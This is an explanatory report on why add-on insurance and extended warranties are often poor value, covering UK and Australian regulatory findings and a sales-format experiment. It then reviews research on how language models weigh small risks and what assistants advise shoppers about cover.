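With a competitive ratio of 50%, the figure for GAP insurance is £152m × (1 − 10/50), or about £121 million. The lower estimates use a competitive ratio of 30% and assume that no price could fall by more than half. These assumptions are cautious because the average ratio across general insurance was 64% in 2012. The FCA also noted that the claims ratio for extended warranties on electrical goods rose from about 20% to 50% after earlier UK authorities changed how shops could sell them.

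Customers may get some of the overpayment back through lower car prices. A dealer who expects to make £250 on GAP insurance can afford to sell the car for less, and competition may force dealers to do so. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one price makes another rise. The FCA didn't measure the effect but thought it very unlikely that customers got everything back. Even if they did, people who buy the insurance would be subsidising people who buy only the car.

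Travel insurance is an exception, because the add-on version paid back more than the stand-alone version. Travellers buy this cover often, price comparison websites list it, and only 13% of add-on buyers had not thought about it before the day they bought it. So the add-on format does not by itself make cover poor value, and stand-alone cover can also be poor value, as the 15% for stand-alone personal accident insurance shows. At most firms that sold personal accident insurance as an add-on, about one policy in 20,000 to 25,000 led to a payment each year, so almost no buyer could learn from experience what it was worth.

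### An experiment with sales formats

Harris Interactive found that add-on buyers shopped around less, even after controlling for demographics, self-rated financial knowledge, sales channel and price. But a survey cannot prove that the add-on format changes how people shop, because people who go looking for GAP insurance are probably more careful shoppers to begin with, and the controls can't capture every difference between buyers.

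*How does selling insurance as an add-on affect consumer decisions?* (Iscenko, Duke and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by assigning people to sales formats at random. The 1,514 participants, all from a UK survey panel, shopped in a simulated online market for a boiler, a tablet, a laptop, a luxury holiday and car hire. Each product carried a risk of loss, which insurance covered in full. Participants knew the size and probability of the loss. For example, the chance of a boiler breakdown was 4 in 100. The price of insurance varied from 0.9 to 5 times the expected loss.

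Up to eleven sellers offered each product, and their offers differed only in price. Opening a new seller's offer took five seconds at first and longer each time, to imitate the effort of shopping around. Participants could return to an earlier seller without waiting. They took home between 8p and almost £5, depending on how cheaply they bought and whether they suffered an uninsured loss.

Participants shopped in one of five formats. The first group already owned the product and shopped only for insurance. The second saw the prices of the product and the add-on together from the start. The third found out about the add-on only after clicking to buy the product, although they could still back out. The last two groups also got this late offer but could search for separate insurance, either on the same screen or one click away.

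| Format | Insurance buyers who took the first offer they saw | Average price paid for insurance | Participants who missed the cheapest deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance only | 16% | £72 | 4% |
| Add-on price shown from the start | 17% | £89 | 17% |
| Add-on price revealed late | 65% | £102 | 24% |
| Revealed late, rivals on the same screen | 7% | £65 | 20% |
| Revealed late, rivals one click away | 14% | £71 | about 20% |

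Iscenko and colleagues counted participants as missing the cheapest deal if they did not choose the cheapest combination from the sellers they had already visited. Stopping the search early or buying insurance did not count as a mistake.

Comparing the second and third formats isolates the effect of timing. When the price came late, nearly two-thirds of insurance buyers took the first offer, although they could check the add-on of a seller they had already visited with two clicks. Insurance buyers lost £22 on average by missing cheaper deals, compared with £13 when they saw both prices from the start. They also accepted 23% of the offers that cost more than 4.5 times the expected loss, compared with 5% when they saw both prices from the start.

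Sellers gain from showing the insurance price late, even without raising any prices. Out of every 100 participants, 74 bought insurance at an average of £89 when they saw the price from the start, compared with 69 at an average of £102 when they saw it late. If the average expected loss of about £41 holds for both groups, the sellers' margin over claims rises 18%, from about £3,550 to £4,210 per 100 shoppers, and the claims ratio falls from 46% to 40%. Real sellers can also raise prices once they notice that customers have stopped comparing them.

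Participants who saw the monthly price of an annual policy looked at 3.9 insurance offers on average, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the annual price, and paid £81 instead of £76. They lost an average of £12 per product by missing cheaper deals, compared with £8 for the annual-price group. Monthly prices did not make people more likely to buy insurance. But people who saw them were two to three times as likely to change their minds when the annual total appeared, so many had probably underestimated the cost.

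Showing rival offers next to the add-on helped a great deal, but moving them one click away undid some of the benefit. With the extra click, the share of participants who bought the add-on rose from 25% to 30%, even though the average price they paid for it rose from £74 to £86. An assistant that fetched rival quotes unprompted might remove that click, but Iscenko and colleagues did not test any advice.

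The exact numbers probably don't carry over to real shops, as Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy, because real shopping is harder when policies differ in what they cover and a shop may offer several add-ons at once.

False beliefs about risk cannot explain the effect of timing, because the participants knew the odds. Some may still have given small probabilities too much weight, but chance should have spread those people evenly across the formats. Overweighting is also too weak to explain the worst purchases. Tversky and Kahneman's formula turns the boiler's 4% into 9.7%, so someone who weighted the risk that way would pay about 2.4 times the expected loss, well short of 4.5 times.

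### Buyers who don't know they are insured

Harris Interactive contacted people whom firms had recorded as recent insurance buyers. Among them, 19% of add-on buyers did not know they had the insurance, compared with 9% of stand-alone buyers.

A pre-ticked box is an obvious way to sell insurance to someone who doesn't notice. The 19% covers everyone who bought an add-on, however the firm sold it, so it doesn't measure how often pre-ticked boxes have this effect. The FCA chose not to test them in its own research, saying there was already plenty of evidence about them. When it proposed banning them, it said only that some customers were unaware they had bought an add-on.

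There is better evidence that pre-ticked boxes increase sales. The FCA's *General Insurance Add-ons Market Study* (2015) cites earlier work on motor legal expenses insurance, which pays for legal action after a car accident. Up to 80% of customers bought this cover when the seller had selected it for them, compared with 40% when they had to choose it. The figures come from two brands of one large insurer, so differences between the brands' customers may explain some of the gap.

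People who don't know they have insurance are unlikely to claim on it. A large insurer told the FCA that customers claimed least often on pre-ticked policies, slightly more often on add-ons they had chosen and much more often on stand-alone policies. Unawareness lowers the claims ratio, but not by enough to explain the lowest ratios. Suppose 19% of GAP buyers never claim because they have forgotten the policy, and the rest claim whenever they can. If everyone remembered, the claims ratio would rise only from 10% to about 12%.

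### Australian car dealers

Commission played an even larger role in Australia. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, collected three years of data from seven insurers that sold add-on insurance through car dealers. In *A market that is failing consumers* (2016), it reported that customers had paid A$1.6 billion in premiums and received A$144 million in claims, a claims ratio of 9%. The dealers received A$602 million in commission, more than four times what customers got back.

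| Product | Premiums | Claims ratio | Commission as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP insurance | A$631m | 6.3% | 52% |
| Consumer credit insurance | A$507m | 5.0% | 19% |
| Mechanical breakdown insurance | A$321m | 22% | 39% |
| Loan termination insurance | A$98m | 4.4% | 31% |
| Tyre and rim insurance | A$43m | 8.6% | 47% |

Consumer credit insurance covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill, dies or loses their job. Loan termination insurance covers the remaining debt when an ill or injured borrower hands back the car. Mechanical breakdown insurance is an extended warranty on the car, and dealers often sell it under that name.

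These ratios may be a little low. ASIC divided the claims that insurers paid in the three years by the premiums for new policies, many of which last longer than a year. If sales were growing, many claims on the newest policies were still to come. ASIC reduced this problem by leaving out products that insurers had only just launched. Even if the true ratio were 18%, it would be far below the ratios ASIC gives for car insurance (85%) and home insurance (55%).

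Insurers had little reason to cut their prices, because the dealer decided which insurer's policy the customer saw. They competed by offering dealers more commission, and the customer paid for it. ASIC calls this "reverse competition". Two insurers let dealers set the price within a range, and one customer could pay nearly ten times as much as another for the same product.

Australian law allowed a rough test of whether commission drives up prices, because it capped commission on credit-related insurance at 20% for private buyers but not for business users. Four of the seven insurers charged business users more for identical cover and paid dealers more for selling it. ASIC attributed the higher prices to the extra commission, though business users might conceivably claim more often. All four insurers stopped the practice or agreed to.

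The sales process made it hard to compare products. Customers faced up to 41 combinations of products and options, and no insurer had dealers give the full premium for each option before the customer chose. At least one insurer trained dealers to avoid giving the price even when a customer asked. Most scripts made customers refuse each product separately, and some customers eventually accepted one to seem reasonable. One customer described the choice as "I'll take the gunshot to the knee, thanks" after hearing nine offers.

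### Do low ratios persist?

The FCA now publishes claims figures every year, and the latest cover 2025. The table compares them with the 2014 study, but only roughly, because the methods differ.

| Product | 2014 study | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 10% (add-on) | 53% (stand-alone, 2025) |
| Personal accident, add-on | under 9% | 23% (2024) |
| Travel | 52% (add-on), 42% (stand-alone) | 44–48% (2025) |
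| Gadget | no reliable data | 36% (2025) |

Insurance Business' *FCA data reveals deep divide in insurance product value* gives the personal accident figure, and the FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* gives the others. Leaving GAP aside, product averages in 2025 ranged from 17% for wedding and party insurance to 68% for healthcare cash plans, which refund routine costs such as dental check-ups. Motor insurance paid back 59%. The lowest figure in 2024 was 20%, for add-on tyre cover. So low ratios persist, but averages below 10% seem to have become rare.

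Progress has not been steady, though. Payouts on gadget insurance, probably the closest product on the list to an extended warranty, fell from 42% of premiums in 2024 to 36% in 2025. The FCA attributes the fall mainly to higher premiums.

The large apparent improvement in the GAP figure is hard to interpret. The ratio was 7% in 2022, 22% in 2023, 104% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. During this period, the regulator objected to the product's poor value, and several firms stopped selling it for a time.

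A pause in sales can distort the ratio of claims to premiums. A hypothetical insurer sells 1,000 three-year policies a year at £300 each, and each policy costs it £10 a year in claims. With 3,000 policies running, it collects £300,000 a year and pays out £30,000, a ratio of 10%. If it sells only 50 policies the next year, it collects £15,000 but pays £20,500 on the 2,050 policies still running. The ratio jumps to 137%, although a buyer still pays £300 for £30 of expected claims. For this reason, the FCA warns that the recent GAP figures may not yet reflect the product's value.

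### What a claims ratio leaves open

Insurance Post's *FCA holds to claims ratio publication plans* reported that the regulator admitted to substantial industry opposition to its initial plan to publish claims ratios. But according to a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, few respondents disputed that add-ons are often poor value.

Some respondents wanted the regulator to look harder at the waterbed effect, according to theragnbone's blog post *Our thoughts on FCA final report into add-on insurance products* (2014). If profits on GAP insurance make cars cheaper, as this effect implies, a low claims ratio on GAP exaggerates the harm to customers as a group. This is a fair point about total harm, but it isn't a reason for any one customer to buy the policy, because they can get the cheaper car without it.

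The FCA conceded that the claims ratio has other weaknesses. A volcanic ash cloud can push up travel claims, and so the ratio, for a year without making the policies any better. The ratio also doesn't account for peace of mind or the costs of selling policies and handling claims, so a low ratio doesn't always mean high profits. The FCA's *General Insurance Add-Ons Market Study* (2015) listed alternatives, including publishing how often customers claim, how often insurers accept the claim and how much they pay.

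The objection that costs explain low claims ratios is strongest for very cheap policies. If a policy has £2 of expected claims and costs £10 to sell and run, the insurer must charge at least £12 to break even, so the claims ratio cannot sustainably exceed 17%, even under fierce competition. Costs therefore help explain low ratios on some stand-alone products, whose sellers have to advertise. They are a weaker explanation for add-on GAP insurance, because distributors would hardly have made a 62% profit if costs had used up the money.

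People who overpay for add-on GAP insurance probably don't know they could buy it for less elsewhere. The FCA found that a three-year policy on a car worth up to £25,000 cost about £300 as an add-on and £140 separately. Most people would spend an hour looking to save £160 if they knew they could, so the effort of searching is a weaker explanation. It could explain why people accept a bad price when the saving is small, since someone who might save £5 on a £20 policy is sensible not to spend an hour looking.

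Ignorance and inattention are harder to tell apart from misjudged risk. In the FCA's data, about 0.3% of add-on GAP policies led to a claim each year, or 0.9% over three years. A three-year policy that sells for £300 with a 10% claims ratio has £30 of expected claims, so the average payout must be around £3,300 and the break-even probability about 9%. A buyer who acted as if the 0.9% risk were 9% would accept the price. So would a buyer who never thought about the risk and just wanted to finish the paperwork, and the claims ratio would be the same in either case.

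Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting formula gives a 0.9% risk a weight of 3.7%, which makes the policy worth about £123 to someone who knows the true risk. Ordinary risk aversion adds only about £3 for a buyer with £50,000. Together, these effects come close to explaining why someone would pay the stand-alone price of £140, but not the dealer's £300. The rest must come from something else, such as an overestimate of the risk, loss aversion or inattention.

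Overestimating the chance of a claim is an even less complete explanation for Australian mechanical breakdown insurance. ASIC found that the average premium was A$1,482 and the average claim A$940. A customer certain to make one average claim would still lose A$542 by buying the policy, and would need to expect about 1.6 claims to break even. Some customers may have expected several breakdowns or much larger bills. But dealers usually didn't reveal the total price until after the customer had chosen, so many customers probably never compared it with a repair bill. Abito and Salant lowered what people would pay for a warranty by telling them the failure rate. For this policy, telling customers the full premium and the average claim might work better.

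## How language models judge small chances of loss

Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing. Much of it comes from people who worry about breakdowns and buy insurance, so the models may have picked up the errors that make buyers overpay, but they may also have picked up the arithmetic for avoiding them. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same kinds of choices that psychologists give people.

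### How the tests work

The researcher asks a model to choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Models answer partly at random, so the researcher asks each question many times and records how often the model picks each option. The researcher then changes the amounts to find where the model switches options.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) measures loss aversion by offering a model coin tosses that win $6 on tails and lose varying amounts on heads. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 weighs losses between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5 times as heavily as gains. The paper uses the midpoint, 1.35, as the loss-aversion parameter λ.

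Estimating probability weighting takes more choices and a formula. Most researchers use Tversky and Kahneman's, and call its exponent γ. A γ below 1, like the human 0.69, inflates small probabilities, and one above 1 shrinks them. The researcher also assumes that the model doesn't always pick the option that looks better to it:

chance of picking the sure option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D))

Here D is how much better the sure option looks for given values of λ and γ, and β is how reliably the model picks the better-looking option. Software then searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded choices.

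### A $5 policy against a $5,000 loss

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions from psychology, 100 times each. One question offers a choice between losing $5 for certain and taking a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000, which is effectively a choice about whether to buy insurance.

A 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 has an expected loss of exactly $5, so $5 is a fair price for insuring against it. A cautious person with $50,000 (relative risk aversion of 3) should pay up to $5.86. Someone who weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula would treat 0.1% as 0.84% and pay up to $42. Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment chose the sure loss of $5 over the gamble. Most also preferred a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure $5, and overweighting small probabilities explains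 both choices.

Bini and colleagues scored the two questions together, and none of the four main models ever gave the human pair of answers. GPT-4 gave the pair the researchers classed as rational 92% of the time and Llama 3 70B 28% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. On a similar question, Bini and colleagues define "rational" as taking the cautious option both times. If that definition also applies here, GPT-4 usually bought the cover and Claude and Gemini always refused it, because every pair other than the human and rational ones includes a refusal.

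Refusing this policy is a mistake, but it loses the shopper only 86 cents of value. The disagreement between the models is more worrying, because a shopper could get opposite answers to an easy question by switching assistants.

The models also disagreed about whether to accept a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110, the bet in Rabin's calibration argument. GPT-4 and Llama accepted it every time, while Claude refused it 66% of the time and Gemini 88%. Gemini seems cautious about the coin toss but not about the $5,000 loss. Expected utility theory can't easily explain that combination, but loss aversion can, because the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out when both options are losses.

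Ten of the sixteen questions tested beliefs instead of preferences. One, for example, was whether a small hospital records more days with an unusual share of baby boys than a large one (it does, because small samples vary more). Gemini gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude to eight, and Llama to five. Larger and newer models did better on these questions, but their preferences were more like people's.

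This is mildly encouraging for warranties, since false belief seems to be the main reason people overpay for television cover. But a model could pass all ten tests and still be wrong about how often televisions fail. Newer models have also superseded the ones tested, which date from 2022 to 2024. The results show that models can differ a great deal, but they are weak evidence of how a current assistant would choose.

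### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that much of the variation among models depends on training. The models were either reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step before answering, or conversational models, which lack that training.

Everyone chose between the same three pairs of gambles, stated once as gains and once as losses. One of the loss questions resembles expensive insurance, with a choice between losing 3,500 for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Paying the 3,500 is better on average because the chance of loss is above the break-even probability of 70%.

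Ge and colleagues compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent's. For the leading conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and for people it was only 0.14, probably because the study used gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The leading conversational models didn't closely match people either, as none had a correlation with them above 0.42.

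Conversational models often changed their answers when the options swapped places, when gains became losses or when they were asked for an explanation, but reasoning models mostly did not. Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open models and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning was probably the main cause of the difference.

These results are for stated odds, which shoppers rarely have. In a second version, Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The leading reasoning models then chose moderately less like the expected-payoff agent and the conversational models much less like it, while people chose more like it. Customer reviews are more like a list of outcomes than a stated probability, so the choices of an assistant that reads them may be less reliable than its performance on textbook gambles suggests. Short lists are also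 poor evidence for anyone. If an appliance has a 7% chance of failing, there is a 23% chance that none of 20 owners will report a failure.

Loss aversion seems to be weak in newer models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. The estimates of loss aversion (λ) ran from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. Even a model with a λ of 1.59 that folded the premium into the purchase price, as Jindal's analysis assumes buyers do, would pay only about $45 for the $100 warranty. Most of the models still preferred the sure amount when the two options had the same expected value.

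Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. When two of the models saw many outcomes together, this imbalance disappeared in one and slightly reversed in the other. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did. So it would be unwise to use a model's rating of how bad a breakdown would feel to measure what peace of mind is worth.

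### Do models underweight small probabilities?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reported that language models distorted probabilities in the opposite direction from people. Five models and 120 people played a game in which one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, hid a gold coin. They guessed the colour of the coin's box and chose how much to stake. The split between colours ranged from 6–4 to 9–1.

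In the fitted results, all five models treated likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely, more so than people did. Someone with this distortion would be hard to persuade to buy a warranty, but might also go without fire insurance.

The game may exaggerate the distortion, though. A player who only wants the highest average score should stake as much as possible on a 60% chance. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked around 90% regardless of the split. Fitting a formula to such stakes could make a model that is indifferent to risk look as if it treats 60% as close to certain.

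Ge and colleagues' estimates have a similar problem. They don't establish whether GPT-5.1 distorts probabilities. With stated odds, the fitted γ is 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for people, which suggests that both overweight small probabilities about equally. But the fitted values for GPT-5.1 favour the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs of gambles, and a model with no distortion would make the same choices. Ge and colleagues themselves advise against reading much into the exact values.

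Neither team tested a probability below 10%, and Marks and Vollberg used only 50:50 gambles. The risks covered by extended warranties and add-on insurance are mostly lower, for example about 7% for a television breakdown and 0.9% for a claim on a three-year GAP policy. Bini and colleagues did ask about a 0.1% probability, but only with models that have since been superseded. It is therefore still unclear whether current models overweight a 1% risk.

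### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from fitting the formula. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted it to seven models and found that it described two of them too poorly to be useful. The values of γ for the others differed widely. Mistral 7B's γ of 0.58 gives a 7% risk the weight of a 16% risk, which makes the $100 warranty worth about $65. GPT-5-Mini's γ of 2.9 gives the same risk a weight of 0.05%, which makes the warranty worth 20 cents.

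Instructions also affect how models judge risk. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, because they wanted to measure the models' preferences. An assistant advising a shopper, however, should do that calculation. The instruction may also help explain why GPT-5-Mini looks so odd in their results, while the larger GPT-5.1 looks almost perfectly consistent in Ge and colleagues' results.

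The scenario around the numbers can matter even more. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models several scenarios in which every option had the same expected value. The models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when a sports team was losing, but 1% of the time when the game was tied. Describing a business merger as a loss or a gain made almost no difference, and the effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers. The usual pattern disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the choice in mathematical notation. Payne did not test insurance, but a model could plausibly judge the same odds differently when the customer is insuring a boiler than when they are insuring a holiday.

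Models also copy descriptions of human behaviour in their prompts. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.09 for GPT-4o without any reading material. After the model read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, λ rose to 1.79, although the paper treats loss aversion as a bias. With an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion, λ was 1.04. The researchers had told the model to use only the information provided, so these changes partly reflect that instruction.

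Another of their experiments avoids that problem. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 read invented survey results and then made their own choices, without being told to rely on the survey. Qwen2.5's λ was 1.74 after reading that most people avoided losses and about 0.94 after reading the opposite. GPT-4o's λ shifted in the same direction, but less. The size of the survey, 43 people or 10,583, made almost no difference.

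Warning a model about human errors can backfire. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. When they added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes, the share of rational answers to the three questions related to that theory was 29 percentage points lower than with the simple instruction. If current models behave similarly, a web page saying that most customers choose the protection plan could make an assistant more likely to recommend the plan, though none of these studies tested that.

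### Choices that contradict the stated probability

A shopper needs an assistant to estimate the chance of a breakdown and then use that estimate. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests the two steps separately on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families.

The researchers built 200 cases from public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults and machine failures. First they gave the model only the evidence, such as a machine's temperature and wear, and asked for the probability of the event. In a new conversation they gave the same evidence plus the costs of each option, and asked for both a probability and a decision. They worded each decision in eight ways. One wording offered insurance for a premium, while others described bets, trades or a choice between a flat fee and payment by results.

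The right decision depends on a threshold. Let F be the cost of acting when the event doesn't happen, and M the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting is the better choice on average if the probability is at least

p* = F / (F + M)

For insurance, F is the premium, which the buyer pays for nothing if there is no loss. M is the covered loss minus the premium, because an uninsured buyer bears the loss but has saved the premium. So

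p* = premium / (premium + covered loss − premium) = premium / covered loss

which is the break-even probability, or 25% for the $100 warranty.

The models did badly at both steps. When they answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, their probabilities shifted by about 16 to 24 percentage points once the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation. The evidence had not changed, so the probability shouldn't have either. Yamin and colleagues don't report which way the estimates moved. If a model raised a 7% estimate by 20 points, it would pass the 25% threshold and a bad warranty would look like a good buy. (The shift is an average over all the cases, so it may be smaller for low probabilities.)

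Between a quarter and a half of the direct answers also contradicted the probability the model had stated in the same response. A model that chose at random would contradict its own estimate half the time. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the error rate fell to 5–8% for three of them, but the smaller models still made this error much more often.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the decision it implied. This reduced contradictions in direct answers for every model, including on subjects that were not in the training examples. When the three models that already reasoned fairly well wrote out their reasoning, their contradiction rates fell below 2%, provided the wording was familiar. But when the training left out a whole class of wordings, such as insurance and the closely related wording about preventive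 action, the rates for direct answers were still 16% to 43%, so a model that learns the rule from bets and trades may not apply it to insurance.

Another test measured whether models notice when a cost is missing. One example gave the premium for insuring a machine but replaced the cost of a failure with an irrelevant fact, that going uninsured adds four forms to the file. Before training, models that answered directly were right about whether a cost was missing, and which one, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. This matters for warranties because someone who asks, "Is this $100 plan worth it?" has left out the repair bill, which a good assistant should ask for or estimate before recommending anything.

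The training taught the models to act consistently on their risk estimates, but it didn't make those estimates more accurate. A model that wrongly puts an appliance's chance of failing at 30% will consistently buy the $100 warranty. Yamin and colleagues also note that earlier evaluations found the most capable models fairly but not perfectly coherent. The error rates of these small models therefore probably overstate the problem in leading assistants, but they may be realistic for a cheap model that a shop runs on its own computers.

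### Why maximising expected money is a poor standard

Ge et al. and Yamin et al. both compare models with an agent that considers only the average amount of money. This standard is almost exactly right for a warranty, but it can be badly wrong for insurance against a house fire.

The fire policy in the earlier example costs $900 and covers an $84,000 loss, so its break-even probability is 1.07%, well above the 0.3% chance of a fire. A model that maximises expected money would therefore recommend going uninsured, although the policy is worth buying.

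Expected utility theory gives a better threshold. With wealth W and utility u, cover is worth buying if the probability of a loss is at least

[u(W) − u(W − premium)] / [u(W) − u(W − loss)]

If every dollar counts the same, this reduces to the break-even probability. With a relative risk aversion of 3, it gives a very different answer for the fire policy:

| | Appliance warranty | Fire policy |
|---|---|---|
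| Actual chance of loss | 7% | 0.3% |
| Threshold for maximising expected money | 25% | 1.07% |
| Threshold with risk aversion | 24.8% | 0.29% |
| Choice that maximises expected money | Refuse | Refuse |
| Choice with risk aversion | Refuse | Buy |

The simpler standard, maximising expected money, leaves people richer in the long run when risks are small and come up repeatedly, like the twenty warranties in the first section. But a household can't average its losses over twenty house fires, because the first one may destroy most of what it owns.

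Marks and Vollberg object to the standard for a different reason. They argue that people don't experience gains and losses in proportion to the money involved, so a system that maximises expected returns will make choices its users find unacceptable. This is reasonable, but the users may be wrong. The fire example is a stronger objection because it depends only on a dollar being worth more to someone who has lost most of their money, not on anyone's feelings.

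Rewarding models for choosing as people do would be no better, since people overpay for warranties and often skip flood insurance. A fairer test would tell the model how much money the buyer has and then vary the size of the loss. A good model should refuse the warranty and buy the fire policy, but change its answer about the warranty if the buyer has no savings. The prompts that Ge and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues used don't say how much the decision-maker owns, so a model can get full marks without considering wealth.

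### Choosing is not advising

In these experiments, the model chooses for itself or plays a role, such as a loan officer or a coach, and has no money or possessions of its own at stake. An adviser has to estimate how likely a particular buyer is to suffer a loss, whether the buyer could afford it, and how much the risk would worry them.

Marks and Vollberg asked for ratings in the first person to measure the model's own valuation of an outcome rather than its prediction of how a user would feel. The two could easily differ. A model that refuses the $5 policy when choosing for itself might recommend it to a user who sounds anxious. Another might buy the policy but tell users to skip it, because the consumer guides in its training data advise against insuring small losses.

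## What assistants say when asked about cover

A model's choices in gambles with imaginary money are only weak evidence of what it will tell a shopper deciding whether to buy a $100 warranty. To judge that advice, we need some idea of what the shopper should be told.

### What a good answer contains

A good answer to "should I buy this warranty?" covers six points:

1. How often the product fails while the plan runs, and where that figure comes from
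2. What a typical repair costs
3. The break-even probability
4. Protection the buyer already has from the law, the maker or a payment card
5. What the plan excludes, and any deductible
6. Whether the buyer could pay for the repair without much trouble

The failure rate comes first because buyers usually get it wrong and rarely ask for it. In Abito and Salant's experiment, the median price people would pay halved once they knew the failure rate. When the break-even probability is 25%, most buyers should refuse whether the true rate is 5% or 15%, so a rough figure from an owner survey is enough for a firm answer.

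An assistant that summarises web pages can repeat their mistakes. *Think twice about extended warranties* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer article by the nonprofit Consumers' Checkbook, puts the claims ratio on protection plans at Lowe's, a US home improvement chain, at about 16.6%. That figure appears to come from dividing $210 million of claims by $1.27 billion of deferred revenue, which is money customers had paid for cover Lowe's had not yet provided. Dividing the claims by the $561 million that Lowe's counted as sales gives 37%, which fits the article's estimate that Lowe's kept more than 60% as profit.

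According to the same article, most retailers charge $100 for a three-year plan on a major appliance, and the average repair costs less than $200 a visit. At those prices, the chance of needing a repair must be above 50% for the plan to break even, so the $400 repair in the running example makes the warranty look better than many real ones.

A deductible raises the break-even probability further because it reduces what a claim saves the buyer. Apple's AppleCare+ plan costs about $120 a year for a $799 iPhone 17, and most repairs other than a cracked screen carry a $99 deductible. A claim therefore saves the owner at most $700, which makes the break-even probability 17% a year instead of 15%. For damage that would otherwise cost $300 to repair, the break-even probability is 60%.

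A plan adds less when the buyer already has other protection. Shops often advertise "three years of coverage" when the manufacturer's guarantee already covers part of that time, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that many credit cards extend the guarantee for free. Suppose the 7% in the example were the chance of a failure in the first three years, spread evenly over that time. A one-year guarantee would cut the expected loss left for the plan to cover from $28 to $19, and a card that added another year would cut it to $9. EU law also makes sellers liable for at least two years for faults that were present at delivery.

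The right answer can depend on the buyer's finances. Someone with $50,000 should refuse the $100 warranty, but a household that lives on $600 a month, with no savings or credit, may be right to accept it. An assistant usually has to ask which situation the buyer is in.

### Two answers to the same question

Here is an invented answer that covers all six points for the $100 warranty:

> I'd skip it. About 7 in 100 of these machines need a repair while the plan runs, according to the owner survey linked below, and a repair costs around $400. So the plan pays back about $28 on average and costs $100. Your chance of needing a repair would have to be above 25% for it to pay off. The plan also excludes accidental damage, and your credit card may already extend the maker's guarantee, so I'd check that first. My answer could change if you'll use the machine much harder than most people or couldn't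 find $400 for a repair.

And here is one that encourages the buyer's error:

> It depends on how much peace of mind is worth to you. Repairs on these machines can easily cost $400, and a failed control board can cost even more. Modern appliances are full of electronics, so a lot can go wrong. For a one-off $100, you'd avoid a nasty surprise. If an unexpected bill would stress you out, the plan is a sensible choice.

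The second answer never mentions how likely a repair is, although every sentence in it could be true and its tone is reasonable. The shopper therefore compares a $100 warranty with a $400 repair. A shopper who already believed that 20% of these machines fail still believes it, or now believes the rate is higher. With ordinary probability weighting, a 20% chance of failure makes the warranty seem worth $103, so the shopper buys it.

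### Two answers from real assistants

Published examples of real answers tend to fall between these two. *I Asked ChatGPT If Extended Car Warranties Are Worth It* (Kibet, 2026) reports a fairly sensible one, in which ChatGPT advised readers to consider how reliable the car is, how long the manufacturer's warranty still runs, what the contract excludes and whether a large bill would strain their finances. It also suggested asking about deductibles and refunds, and recommended a repair fund as an alternative, since saving $70 a month for three years produces $2,520.

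ChatGPT's answer also correctly compared the warranty's price with the expected cost of repairs. In its example, a buyer should keep the money if the warranty costs $2,500 and expected repairs come to $1,000. But the $1,000 was only an illustration. The answer included no failure rate for any car, though it did include a warning that one major failure can cost thousands of dollars. Readers have to estimate the failure rate themselves, and people tend to guess too high.

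Nobody can give a failure rate for an unnamed car, and Kibet doesn't mention telling ChatGPT which car it was. A better answer would have asked for the model and mileage. The evidence is also thin, because it is a paraphrase of a single answer in an article that was partly AI-generated.

The law firm Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* describes an "admittedly unscientific" test of a popular assistant, which it doesn't name. The lawyers asked how to insure a 2021 BMW X3 in Austin, Texas, then told the assistant to act as their personal insurance agent. It recommended a specific policy and suggested two add-ons, cover for a rental car during repairs and GAP insurance, without saying what either would cost or how often drivers claim.

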